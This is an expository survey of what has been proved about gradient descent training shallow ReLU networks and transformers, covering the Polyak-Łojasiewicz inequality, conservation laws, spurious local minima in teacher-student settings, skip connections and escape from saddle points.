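# What has been proved about how gradient descent trains shallow networks and transformers

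## What a theorem about training a network states

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function fits a set of examples. Almost all training uses some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly works out how the error changes with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Classical optimisation theory guarantees that this works when the error is a convex function of the weights, shaped roughly like a bowl with a single bottom. The error of a neural network is not convex, so the guarantee does not apply. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) repeats the known result that finding the best weights is NP-hard even for simple networks. Nobody therefore expects any method to find them quickly in every case, but in practice gradient descent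 still usually gets the error of a large network close to zero.

A theorem that explains this success has to assume something that rules out the hard cases. Most such theorems concern shallow networks, which have one hidden layer, or very small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that every weight, gradient and update rule can be inspected, but these pieces interact in complicated ways, so theorists look for settings simple enough to solve.

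### Two architectures and a loss

A two-layer network takes an input vector x and computes

f(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x) + c₂σ(w₂·x) + … + cₘσ(wₘ·x).

Each of the m terms is a neuron. It takes the inner product of its weight vector wⱼ with the input, applies the activation function σ, and multiplies the result by the output weight cⱼ. The usual σ is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying wⱼ by any positive number and dividing cⱼ by the same number leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged, so every good choice of weights has others arbitrarily close to it that are equally good.

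A transformer reads a sequence of vectors x₁, …, x_T, one per token (a word or a piece of one). Its characteristic part is the attention layer, which mixes information between positions. For position t it computes

score(t,i) = (Qxₜ)·(Kxᵢ)/√k

weight(t,i) = exp(score(t,i)) / Σⱼ exp(score(t,j))

output(t) = Σᵢ weight(t,i) Vxᵢ

where Q, K and V are trainable matrices and k is the length of the vectors Qxₜ and Kxᵢ. The middle line is the softmax: it turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that add up to one. Practical transformers stack many attention layers and put two-layer networks between them.

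The symbol θ stands for all the weights together. The loss L(θ) measures the error, typically as half the squared difference between the network's output and the correct label y. The empirical loss is the average of this error over the n training examples, and the population loss is its expected value over the distribution the examples come from. Training can use only the empirical loss, but users care about the population loss, which can be estimated from the test error on fresh data.

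Gradient descent updates the weights by θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent replaces the gradient with an estimate from one random example or a small batch, which is correct on average but noisy. As the step size goes to zero, gradient descent becomes gradient flow, the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Sontag (2025), in *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization*, describes gradient descent as Euler's method applied to this flow. Many proofs treat only the flow, because calculus is easier than tracking discrete steps.

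All of these methods stop only where the gradient is zero (on average, for the stochastic version). Such a point is called a critical point or stationary point. It may be a global minimum, a saddle, or a spurious local minimum, where the loss is lower than at all nearby points but higher than at the global minimum. Small downhill steps cannot escape a spurious local minimum. At a strict saddle, the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, which means that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has a negative eigenvalue.

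Strict saddles are fairly harmless. Sontag states a theorem for real-analytic losses (those locally equal to a power series) in which every critical point that is not a global minimum is a strict saddle. If trajectories stay bounded, gradient flow converges to a global minimum from all starting points except a set of measure zero. The theorem gives no rate, and a path that passes close to a saddle can stay near it for a long time. Non-strict saddles are worse. For example, the loss ½(abc − 1)² has a critical point at a = b = c = 0 where all second derivatives vanish, and the loss decreases from there only through its third-order term. Wendin and Altafini note that such points often occur with plateaus, where training may slow so much that the user stops it too early.

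### Why two inequalities give exponential decay

The standard route to a convergence rate needs two conditions. One is smoothness: the gradient changes no faster than the weights do, up to a constant β, so that ‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖. It follows that the loss never rises above a certain parabola:

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (β/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

Now let θ′ be the result of one gradient step, θ − η∇L(θ). If η is at most 1/β, the right-hand side simplifies to

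L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) − (η/2)‖∇L(θ)‖².

Every step therefore lowers the loss by at least η/2 times the squared gradient norm. The total decrease over T steps cannot exceed the initial gap G(θ₀), where G(θ) is the loss minus its minimum value, so at least one of the squared gradient norms is no larger than 2G(θ₀)/(ηT). Smoothness alone thus guarantees that gradient descent reaches a point with a small gradient if it runs long enough, but not that the loss there is close to its minimum.

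The missing ingredient is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz or PL inequality, which Polyak introduced in 1963. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that, everywhere,

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μG(θ).

In words, the slope can be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum. Substituting this inequality into the previous line shows that each step shrinks the gap by at least a fixed proportion, G(θ′) ≤ (1 − ημ)G(θ), so after t steps G(θₜ) ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ G(θ₀). For gradient flow, the gap falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², which is at least 2μG, so it decays at least as fast as e^(−2μt). Researchers in optimisation call this exponential decay "linear convergence" because the logarithm of the gap falls along a straight line. With η = 1/β and β/μ = 100, cutting the gap a thousandfold takes at most about 700 steps.

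Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give this proof for η = 1/β, and the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) extends it to every smaller step size. The proof does not assume convexity. For example, x² + 3sin²x is not convex but satisfies the PL inequality with μ = 1/32. A function that satisfies PL can have many minima, but every critical point is a global minimum. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, proves that the weights also converge to a point. For stochastic gradients of bounded size, Karimi and colleagues show that a constant step size gives exponential decay only down to a floor proportional to the step size, while a suitably shrinking step size removes the floor but slows the decay to order 1/t.

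Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022), in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization*, proved that for smooth functions the PL inequality is necessary as well as sufficient for linear convergence to the optimal value. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, points out that neural network losses in general satisfy neither smoothness nor PL over the whole weight space. Proofs must therefore use versions of these conditions that hold only in the region gradient descent passes through during training.

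### The smallest non-convex case

Two weights are enough to see how that works. Take a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, with no activation function, and train it on a single example with input 1 and label 1. The loss is

L(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The gradient of the loss is (ab − 1) times the vector (b, a). It vanishes only at the origin, where the loss is ½, and on the two branches of the hyperbola ab = 1, where the loss is zero. At the origin, the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The loss falls if both weights move slightly from the origin in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. The origin is therefore a strict saddle, and the loss has no spurious minima.

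Squaring the gradient gives ½‖∇L‖² = (a² + b²)L. This looks like the PL inequality, except that the place of the constant μ is taken by a² + b², which shrinks to zero at the origin. No positive constant works everywhere. Smoothness fails at the other end: on the curve of minima the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the sharpness, equals a² + b², and this grows without limit as one moves out along a branch. (Sharpness also limits how large a step gradient descent can take.)

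What rescues the argument is a conserved quantity. Under gradient flow

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2ab(ab − 1) + 2ab(ab − 1) = 0,

so the imbalance q = a² − b² keeps its initial value for ever. Since a² + b² is never smaller than |q|, any start with q ≠ 0 stays away from the saddle, a PL inequality with μ = |q| holds along its whole path, and the loss decays at least as fast as e^(−2|q|t). Two lines remain on which q = 0. On a = b the flow still reaches a minimum unless it starts at the origin itself. On a = −b it runs into the saddle. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, prove this for any number of hidden units: gradient flow reaches a global minimum from every start except those with a = −b.

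The starting point affects how fast the flow converges and which solution it reaches, as well as whether it succeeds. The points (2, 0) and (0.1, 0.1) have almost the same loss, 0.50 and 0.49. From (2, 0), where the imbalance is 4, the loss falls below 0.0002 after one unit of time. From (0.1, 0.1), the flow first has to leave the neighbourhood of the saddle, and the loss is still 0.43 after the same time. The first flow ends near (2.06, 0.49) and the second at (1, 1). Both solutions compute the same function and so have the same loss, but the flow conserves the imbalance, so its initial value determines which of the two the flow reaches.

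Real networks have similar conservation laws. In a two-layer ReLU network, gradient flow keeps cⱼ² − ‖wⱼ‖² constant for each neuron. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) traces these laws to the rescaling of wⱼ against cⱼ described above. For networks with several layers and no activation function, Wendin and Altafini give a matrix version that links each pair of neighbouring layers.

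A theorem about gradient flow does not automatically hold for gradient descent, whose finite steps break the conservation law. In the two-weight example, one step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so the imbalance slowly shrinks. Beneventano and Woodworth still proved exponential convergence for moderate step sizes, but their argument is much longer than the one for the flow, mostly because they had to show that the imbalance does not shrink too far before the path has passed the saddle.

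### Teachers, students and Gaussian inputs

The teacher-student setting lets researchers control the correct answers in the data when they study a network with nonlinear neurons. A fixed network, the teacher, produces the labels, and a second network, the student, is trained to match them. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher and the same architecture otherwise, the minimal loss is zero, so a run that stops at a positive loss has failed to reach the minimum. Researchers can also compare the student's neurons with the teacher's one by one.

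Most of this work also assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates, because averages over such inputs have closed formulas. For two ReLU neurons with weight vectors w and v at an angle φ, the expected product of their outputs is ‖w‖‖v‖(sin φ + (π − φ)cos φ)/2π. *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* (2017) derives a similarly explicit formula for the gradient of the population loss. Averaging also removes the kinks of the ReLU, except where a neuron's weights are all zero. The Gaussian assumption also reduces the number of variables needed to describe training. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes training entirely through the inner products of the student's weight vectors with each other and with the teacher's. With two neurons in each network,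 there are seven such inner products, however many coordinates the input has.

The drawback is that Gaussian inputs, unlike images and text, are distributed the same way in every direction, so any structure the student learns must come from the teacher.

A student network can fit its teacher perfectly without having found the teacher's neurons. *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (2021) notes that a ReLU student can reach zero loss while one of its neurons points in a direction that no teacher neuron has. For example, a teacher might have three neurons with output weights of 1 and weight vectors of equal length that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that they sum to zero. Flipping the sign of all three vectors leaves the network's function unchanged, but no flipped vector points in the same direction as any of the originals.

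The word "overparameterised" has two meanings in this literature. Huang and colleagues use it for a student with more neurons than its teacher, and remark that practitioners usually mean a model with more parameters than training examples. A six-neuron student learning from a five-neuron teacher is overparameterised in the first sense, but not in the second if it trains on the population loss, which in effect gives it infinitely many examples. Results proved for one sense do not carry over to the other. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) cites proofs that networks large enough relative to their data have no spurious minima, but treats them as inapplicable to the population loss with Gaussian inputs. The second sense also underlies the neural tangent kernel, a tool for very wide networks whose weights hardly move.

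### Five questions for any theorem

Headlines such as "gradient descent provably converges" hide most of what matters. Five questions bring it out.

1. Which architecture? Depth, width and activation function all count, and so does whether every layer trains or some weights stay frozen.
2. Which data? The answer may be any finite training set, Gaussian inputs with a teacher, or something narrower.
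3. Which initialisation? The two-weight example shows how much can hang on it.
4. Which algorithm? Gradient flow, gradient descent with a stated step size, and stochastic gradient descent are three different claims.
5. What does the theorem conclude? It may promise a stationary point, zero training loss, or low test error. A stationary point can be as bad as the origin of the two-weight example, where the network outputs zero whatever the input. Zero training loss leaves open what happens on new inputs. A proof that the population loss goes to zero settles that as well, for the distribution it assumes.

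Here are the answers for the two-weight example and for two recent theorems of much wider scope, Wang's and one from *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026).

| | Two-weight example | Mu and Klabjan | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | two weights, no activation function | feedforward, any width and depth, smooth activations (not ReLU) | a broad family, including multi-layer transformers under a width condition |
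| Data | one example | any finite training set | a broad class of datasets |
| Initialisation | any except a = −b | any | almost any |
| Algorithm | gradient flow | gradient descent, with steps small relative to the current weights and loss | gradient descent with suitable step sizes |
| Conclusion | zero training loss | the smallest gradient so far tends to zero | arrival near a stationary point |

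Mu and Klabjan's theorem covers networks without activation functions, every dataset and every starting point. It therefore covers the two-weight example started on the line a = −b, where gradient descent with small steps ends at the saddle, with a loss of ½. Because of such cases, no theorem with assumptions this broad could guarantee more than reaching a stationary point.

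## Local minima in shallow networks

A proof that gradient descent finds more than a stationary point has to use the shape of the particular loss. The most convenient shape would have no spurious local minima. Two-layer ReLU networks with a teacher and Gaussian inputs can have such minima, though several groups in the 2010s hoped to prove otherwise. How much this matters depends on how often training gets stuck in them, and on whether a wider student gets stuck less often.

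### Minima, valleys and luck

Calling a loss landscape "benign" can mean that it has no spurious local minima. It can also mean that it has no spurious valleys, which means that for any loss level, every connected piece of the set of points with loss at or below that level contains a global minimum. Or it can mean only that training rarely ends in the spurious minima that exist. These claims are not equivalent, even for a single neuron.

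Let the network be c·ReLU(wx), with one Gaussian input x, and let the target be ReLU(x). If w is negative, the network and the target are never active on the same input, and the loss is ¼(c²w² + 1). At c = 0 and w = −1 the loss is ¼ and no nearby point has a lower one, so this is a spurious local minimum. It does not lie in a spurious valley, though, because the loss stays at ¼ as w moves from −1 to 1 with c held at zero, and then falls to zero as c rises to 1. Gradient descent does not follow this path, because the gradient at the starting point is zero. Gradient flow from any start with w < 0 never gets below ¼, so at least half of all random starts fail even though the landscape has no spurious valleys.

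The example is a version of one that Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) use in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* to show that an idle neuron, one with output weight zero, can be stuck. They also prove that this cannot happen with three or more inputs. In that case, an idle neuron can turn slightly without changing the loss, so at a local minimum, switching it on must give no first-order decrease in the loss for any nearby direction. Because this decrease is an analytic function of direction, it is then zero in every direction, which forces the loss to be zero. Other kinds of flat minima remain possible. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the width bounds of Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2019) exclude spurious valleys but not flat spurious minima.

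### Two cases without spurious minima

Without an activation function, a two-layer network computes BAx, where A holds the hidden weights and B the output weights. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that its squared loss has no spurious local minima, under mild conditions on the data. For example, when the inputs have identity covariance, the loss is, up to a constant, ½‖BA − M‖², where M is the best linear map from inputs to labels. At every critical point, BA keeps some of the singular directions of M and drops the others. If there is one hidden neuron, M has singular values 2 and 1, and BA keeps only the direction with singular value 1, then the loss is ½·2² = 2. Rotating the kept direction by a small angle ε towards the dropped one and refitting lowers the loss to 2 − (3/2)sin²ε, so the critical point is a strict saddle. The same rotation works whenever BA keeps a direction with a smaller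 singular value and drops one with a larger singular value.

In 2016, Kawaguchi extended the result to linear networks of any depth. His proof moves a supposed spurious minimum slightly, without changing the loss, to a point where the layers have the highest rank their widths allow. An argument like the one for two layers then applies. However, with three or more layers, some saddles are no longer strict, such as the origin for the loss ½(abc − 1)².

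Quadratic activations allow a different argument. If σ(z) = z² and all output weights are 1, the network computes xᵀSx with S = w₁w₁ᵀ + … + wₘwₘᵀ. The squared loss is convex in S, though not in the weights. At a critical point, the gradient G of the loss with respect to S satisfies Gwⱼ = 0 for every neuron j. Suppose there are at least as many neurons as inputs.

- If the weight vectors span the input space, G must be zero, and by convexity the point is a global minimum.
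- If they do not, they are linearly dependent. One can then add small multiples of any vector u to the neurons, in proportions that make the first-order changes in S cancel. This turns S into S + ε²uuᵀ and changes the loss by about ε²uᵀGu. At a local minimum, uᵀGu therefore cannot be negative for any u.

In the second case, the loss is convex in S, so its value at any other matrix S′ that a network can produce is at least its value at S plus the inner product of G with S′ − S. The inner product of G with S is zero because Gwⱼ = 0, and the inner product of G with S′ is not negative. The loss at S′ is therefore at least the loss at S, so every local minimum is global, whatever the data.

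A ReLU network does not depend on its weights through a single matrix in this way, and neither argument carries over.

### ReLU students that get stuck

Safran and Shamir, in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a student and a teacher with output weights fixed at 1 and Gaussian inputs. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which looks like the easiest case. They proved that the population loss has spurious local minima when student and teacher both have k neurons, for every k from 6 to 20. They proved the same for students with one extra neuron and teachers with 8 neurons or with 10 to 19. With fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum. (For two neurons the critical points can be classified completely.)

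Nobody knows a formula for the points where the gradient of this loss vanishes. Safran and Shamir therefore let gradient descent find a candidate w and then proved that a minimum lies next to it. Suppose that the gradient at w has length at most ε, that the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is λ > 0, and that B bounds the third derivatives nearby. Then at distance t from w, in any direction,

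loss ≥ L(w) − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough, there is a distance at which the right-hand side exceeds L(w). The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of that radius around w than at w, so its lowest point within the sphere lies strictly inside and is a local minimum. If L(w) is also well above zero and the sphere is tiny, that minimum cannot have zero loss. A computer checked the inequalities using arithmetic whose digits are guaranteed to be correct. For six neurons, the sphere has a radius of about 10⁻⁷ and the loss is at least 0.025. The minima persist under small changes to the teacher, so they also exist for nearly all teachers with random Gaussian weights when the input dimension is high.

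At the six-neuron minimum, five student neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron, with a component of 0.987 along it. The sixth student neuron points away from the remaining teacher neuron, with a component of −0.60 along it. The other five compensate by each leaning towards that teacher neuron, with a component of 0.308.

To measure how often training ends in spurious minima, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of student and teacher sizes. They certified almost every stuck run by the same method. When the student and teacher were the same size, 0.3% of runs got stuck at 6 neurons, 34.6% at 10, 80.3% at 15 and 94% at 20. With one extra student neuron, the share was far lower, but it still rose from 0.1% for an 8-neuron teacher to 49.1% for a 19-neuron one. With two or more extra neurons, and at most 20 in total, they found no spurious minima.

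The failures are frequent but small. The six-neuron teacher's output has a variance of 2.05 and the stuck student has a mean squared error of 0.05, so the student accounts for more than 97% of the variance. For 20 neurons, the average stuck run accounts for about 99%. A practitioner might not notice errors this small, but a 94% failure rate rules out a theorem that guarantees zero loss.

### Adding a neuron or two

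Suppose a student network is stuck at a local minimum, and we replace one of its neurons with two copies that have the same direction and whose sizes add up to that of the original. The network still computes the same function, but the copies can now turn in opposite directions. According to Huang and colleagues, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2021 that, under a condition on the size of the weights, this splitting gives the Hessian a negative eigenvalue, so the minimum becomes a saddle.

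This does not rule out other minima in the wider landscape that are not split copies of old ones. In *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani and Field (2022) followed families of critical points as the number of teacher neurons d grows. The families differ in how much of the problem's symmetry they keep. The points in one family are unchanged by any relabelling of the neurons together with the matching input coordinates. When the student has as many neurons as the teacher, these points are spurious minima. Adding one neuron to the student turns them into saddles for large d, because the Hessian then has an eigenvalue that tends to ¼ − (1 + √5)/(4π), or about −0.0075. This eigenvalue is so close to zero that gradient descent would leave the saddles slowly.

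Another family singles out one teacher neuron and treats the remaining d − 1 alike, as in the six-neuron example. When the student and teacher are the same size, this family consists of spurious minima for d ≥ 6. With one extra student neuron, the family still consists of spurious minima for d ≥ 8. Two extra neurons remove these minima and create no new ones in the family, so removing the less symmetric minima takes more neurons. Arjevani and Field derived part of the Hessian's spectrum analytically and computed the rest numerically from series in powers of 1/√d.

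Huang and colleagues sorted the minima by the number of anti-aligned neurons, which are student neurons that point away from the teacher neurons they are paired with.

The equations for the stationary points, written in terms of inner products between weight vectors, are exact. To solve them, Huang and colleagues assumed that neurons within each group, aligned or anti-aligned, have the same inner products. They took this ansatz, a guess at the form of the solution, from simulated runs. It leaves 11 equations when student and teacher have equal sizes, which they solved numerically. The resulting loss levels match those at which simulated training stops. They tested stability by simulation, nudging the weights and checking whether training returned to the stationary point.

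For a 17-neuron teacher they followed gradient flow on the population loss from 10,000 random starts at each of three student sizes:

| Final state in the runs of Huang and colleagues | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| One anti-aligned neuron | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Two anti-aligned neurons | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
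| Three anti-aligned neurons | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| Four anti-aligned neurons | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The remaining runs had more anti-aligned neurons or had not settled. A second table in the same paper gives 77.50% instead of 99.63% for gradient descent with 19 student neurons, so the size of the last gain is uncertain. None of Safran and Shamir's runs with two extra neurons got stuck, which supports the higher figure.

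Huang and colleagues infer that one extra neuron removes all the minima with a single anti-aligned neuron, but not all those with two or more. The second claim is well supported, but the first seems too strong. They found no stable solution with a single anti-aligned neuron numerically, and no run ended in one. However, Arjevani and Field's family of minima with one odd teacher neuron persists with one extra student neuron from d = 8 onward. Safran and Shamir certified a member of this family, which 1 run in 1,000 reached. Similar minima may well exist at d = 17, even if very few runs reach them.

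### A minimum that survives every width

After their experiments, Safran and Shamir conjectured that enough extra neurons might remove all spurious minima for their orthonormal teachers. This does not hold for all teachers. Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a teacher with two inputs and three neurons. Each neuron has output weight 1 and a weight vector of length 1, and the three vectors are at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. For this teacher, the population loss has a spurious local minimum for every student with three or more neurons.

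At the minimum for three student neurons, the weight vectors lie at about 65, 190 and 320 degrees, each within 11 degrees of the opposite of a teacher neuron. If the teacher neurons were exactly 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example, a student with neurons pointing exactly opposite them would fit the teacher perfectly. Here the teacher's weight vectors do not quite sum to zero, so the student has an error of about 1.7% of the variance of the teacher's output.

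The existence proof follows Safran and Shamir's approach, using exact fractions and a bound on the curvature throughout a small box. Zimmermann and colleagues extended the result from three student neurons to any larger number by splitting one of them. Their argument uses the rate at which the loss changes when a small new neuron is added at a given angle. At a critical point, this rate is zero at the angle of every active neuron. If it is positive on both sides of such an angle, moving some of the neuron's weight to neighbouring angles raises the loss, so the point is still a minimum after the split. They proved that one neuron of the three-neuron student satisfies this condition. Splitting it gives a minimum at every larger width, and these minima are flat because weight can move between the copies without changing the loss.

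Extra neurons at such a minimum are therefore redundant. More generally, for two inputs and positive output weights, the student neurons at a critical point have at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has neurons, however wide the student is. Zimmermann and colleagues also proved that, for two or more inputs, the active student neurons at every local minimum with non-negative output weights lie in the span of the teacher's weight vectors, so even a student stuck at a poor minimum depends only on the part of the input that the teacher uses.

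### Why a linear connection helps

The cure that Zimmermann and colleagues propose is to add a trainable linear term b·x to the output, a skip connection from the inputs straight past the hidden layer. It rests on the identity

ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2.

The first part is even, so it is the same for z and −z. The second is linear. Applied to every neuron, the identity splits the whole network into an even function and the linear function ½(Σcⱼwⱼ)·x. Gaussian inputs x and −x are equally likely, so the errors in the two parts are uncorrelated and the loss is a plain sum:

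loss = loss of the even part + ⅛‖Σcⱼwⱼ − Σc*ₖvₖ‖²,

where vₖ and c*ₖ are the teacher's weight vectors and output weights.

The even part is the same for a neuron and its mirror image, but the linear part differs. The linear part depends only on the sum of the weight vectors, so other neurons can correct for one that points the wrong way. This happens in the six-neuron minimum. The student's weight vectors add up to 0.94 along the missed teacher neuron and to 1.01 along each of the others, while the teacher's add up to 1 along each. The linear error makes up only about 2% of the loss. The student gets the linear part nearly right by distorting the even part. A test by Huang and colleagues fits this reading. They did a few runs with the activation function erf, which is odd and so has no even part, and found no anti-aligned neurons.

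With a trainable skip connection, b can always match the linear part, so only the even loss remains. A flipped neuron then adds no loss, because ReLU(v·x) = ReLU(−v·x) + v·x and b can supply the v·x term.

Zimmermann and colleagues proved that the skip connection removes every spurious minimum where the student's output weights are non-negative. The result holds for any number of inputs, provided that the teacher's output weights are positive, its weight vectors lie in a common plane, and the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher.

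The proof represents each neuron by the line through its weight vector, since the even part ignores the sign. At a spurious minimum, a teacher line must lie between any two neighbouring student lines. If two student neurons shared a line, turning them apart could lower the loss, so all student lines must be different. The student therefore has at most as many neurons as the teacher, which rules out spurious minima for wider students. When the numbers are equal, the proof constructs a direction in which the loss curves downwards.

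Zimmermann and colleagues extracted the main ideas from proofs written by language models, and the proof checker Lean verified every theorem. The proof of downward curvature when the sizes are equal depends on a long trigonometric inequality found by AI-assisted search, and they report that repeated attempts to turn it into a readable argument failed. The result is certain, but this step does little to explain why it holds.

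The theorem does not cover students whose output weights can become negative, or the orthonormal teachers with six or more neurons, whose weight vectors do not lie in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the planar condition is unnecessary. On finite samples, the theorem rules out only minima that are the lowest point within a ball of fixed radius, and only if the sample resembles the Gaussian distribution closely enough for that radius.

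### What width buys

In every experiment described here, extra neurons made training more likely to succeed. The proofs partly explain this, because they show that adding neurons turns particular families of minima into saddles. But a fixed number of extra neurons helps less as the problem grows. With one extra neuron, training almost always succeeds for a teacher with 8 neurons but fails about half the time for a teacher with 19.

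Making the student wider does not by itself guarantee that all local minima are global, because with the three-neuron teacher the loss has a spurious local minimum at every finite width. Gradient flow that starts close enough to this minimum stays near it. Gradient flow can still reach a global minimum from nearly every random start, since a wide student begins with neurons pointing in many directions, including some where increasing a neuron's size lowers the loss. The proofs of global convergence at infinite width depend on having such neurons throughout training. For finite students, the useful question is which starting points lead to a global minimum, and this can't be determined from a list of the minima.

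## Two ReLU neurons: a training run solved from start to finish

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with two ReLU student neurons and two ReLU teacher neurons, gradient descent reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. The proof combines a complete list of the critical points with a general theorem about strict saddles. The paper also works out the route that training takes from small initial weights.

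### Why gradient descent leaves strict saddles

The loss x² − y² has a strict saddle at the origin. With a step size of ¼, each step of gradient descent halves x and multiplies y by 1.5. The path converges to the saddle only if it starts on the line y = 0, and a random start has probability zero of lying on that line.

*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) extended this to any twice continuously differentiable loss that is smooth with constant β, for step sizes η below 1/β. Close to a strict saddle, the points from which gradient descent converges to it lie in a set of zero volume, a curved version of the line y = 0. A more distant start converges to the saddle only if some number of steps carries it into this set. One step reduces the distance between two points by at most a fraction ηβ of that distance. Since ηβ is below 1, two different points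 cannot land on the same spot, so every step can be reversed. Tracing the set backwards one step at a time gives countably many sets, each of zero volume. Every start that converges to the saddle lies in one of them, and together they still have zero volume.

This gives gradient descent a counterpart to Sontag's theorem for gradient flow. If every critical point is a local minimum or a strict saddle, and gradient descent converges, then it converges to a local minimum from almost every start.

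Lee and colleagues treat each saddle separately, which works when there are countably many. But the saddles of neural networks often form continuous families. Panageas and Piliouras handle these in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) by covering a family with countably many small neighbourhoods. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the argument to related algorithms such as coordinate descent and mirror descent.

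### How long the escape can take

None of this bounds how long the escape takes. In the example, y takes about 34 steps to reach 1 from 10⁻⁶, and twice as many from 10⁻¹². The escape time grows with the logarithm of 1/y, where y is the starting value, so it is rarely a problem for a single saddle.

Slow escape can be a serious problem when gradient descent meets several saddles in a row. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed a loss in d dimensions on which gradient descent passes d saddles in a row. While it escapes from one saddle, the coordinate along which it must later leave the next one shrinks. A slower escape therefore brings the path closer to the next saddle, and each escape takes longer than the one before by a constant factor. The total time is exponential in d, even though the starting point is drawn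 uniformly from a cube and the loss has no extreme slopes or curvatures. Adding a small random displacement whenever the gradient becomes small makes each escape take about equally long, so the total time is polynomial. Bounding the time for plain gradient descent requires knowing which saddles the path meets and how closely it approaches them.

### Losses with kinks

The theorem of Lee and colleagues does not apply directly to a ReLU network trained on a finite set, because the loss has kinks. Tracing sets backwards requires only that a gradient step never maps a set of positive volume to a set of zero volume, but even this can fail. One example is the loss that equals ½θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 for θ between −2 and 2, and θ² elsewhere. With a step size of ½, gradient descent from any start outside that interval lands exactly on θ = 0, a local maximum, and stays there. With a step size of ¼, the first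 step only halves θ.

The example comes from *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025), which proves that for networks with piecewise analytic activations, including ReLU, this kind of failure happens only for a negligible set of step sizes. The result holds for fully connected, convolutional and softmax attention layers, for any training data and for stochastic gradient descent. Away from the kinks, one step compresses volume to zero only where the determinant of I − ηH is zero, where η is the step size and H is the Hessian. This determinant is an analytic function of the weights, so it is zero either everywhere, which happens only for exceptional η, or on a set of zero volume.

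This repairs one step of the argument, but a full proof must also show that the saddles are strict and that the set of saddles has zero volume. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar note that the second point needs care when there are more parameters than training examples, and cite a proof for smooth activations. Some ReLU networks have worse critical points. If every neuron is inactive on every training example, the loss is flat around those weights, and a random start can land in the flat region.

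The population loss with Gaussian inputs avoids most of these difficulties. For two neurons, it is twice continuously differentiable wherever neither student weight vector is zero.

### The complete list of critical points

The teacher is ReLU(v₁·x) + ReLU(v₂·x), where v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors and the angle α between them is at most 90 degrees. The student has the same form, with trainable vectors w₁ and w₂ and output weights fixed at 1. The two directions that matter are the bisector, along v₁ + v₂, and the splitting direction, along v₁ − v₂.

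Li and colleagues found every critical point at which both student vectors are nonzero. For a right angle, their formulas give the values below. For comparison, a student that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.659.

| Position of the two students | Lengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| each on a different teacher vector | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| both along the bisector | adding up to 1.51 | 0.089 |
| both opposite to the bisector | adding up to 0.10 | 0.657 |
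| one along the bisector, one opposite | 1.51 and 0.10 | 0.086 |
| tilted out of the teacher plane by 29 degrees, to opposite sides of the bisector | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.074 |

All except the first are strict saddles. When both students lie along the bisector, only their total length s affects the output, and the best total is

s = (2/π)[(π − α/2)cos(α/2) + sin(α/2)].

To show that the list is complete, Li and colleagues first proved that at a critical point the parts of w₁ and w₂ outside the teacher plane lie along a single line. This reduces the problem to three dimensions, however many inputs there are. They then showed that if either student is outside the teacher plane, neither has a component along the splitting direction. That left two problems, each in a plane, which they solved with trigonometric inequalities.

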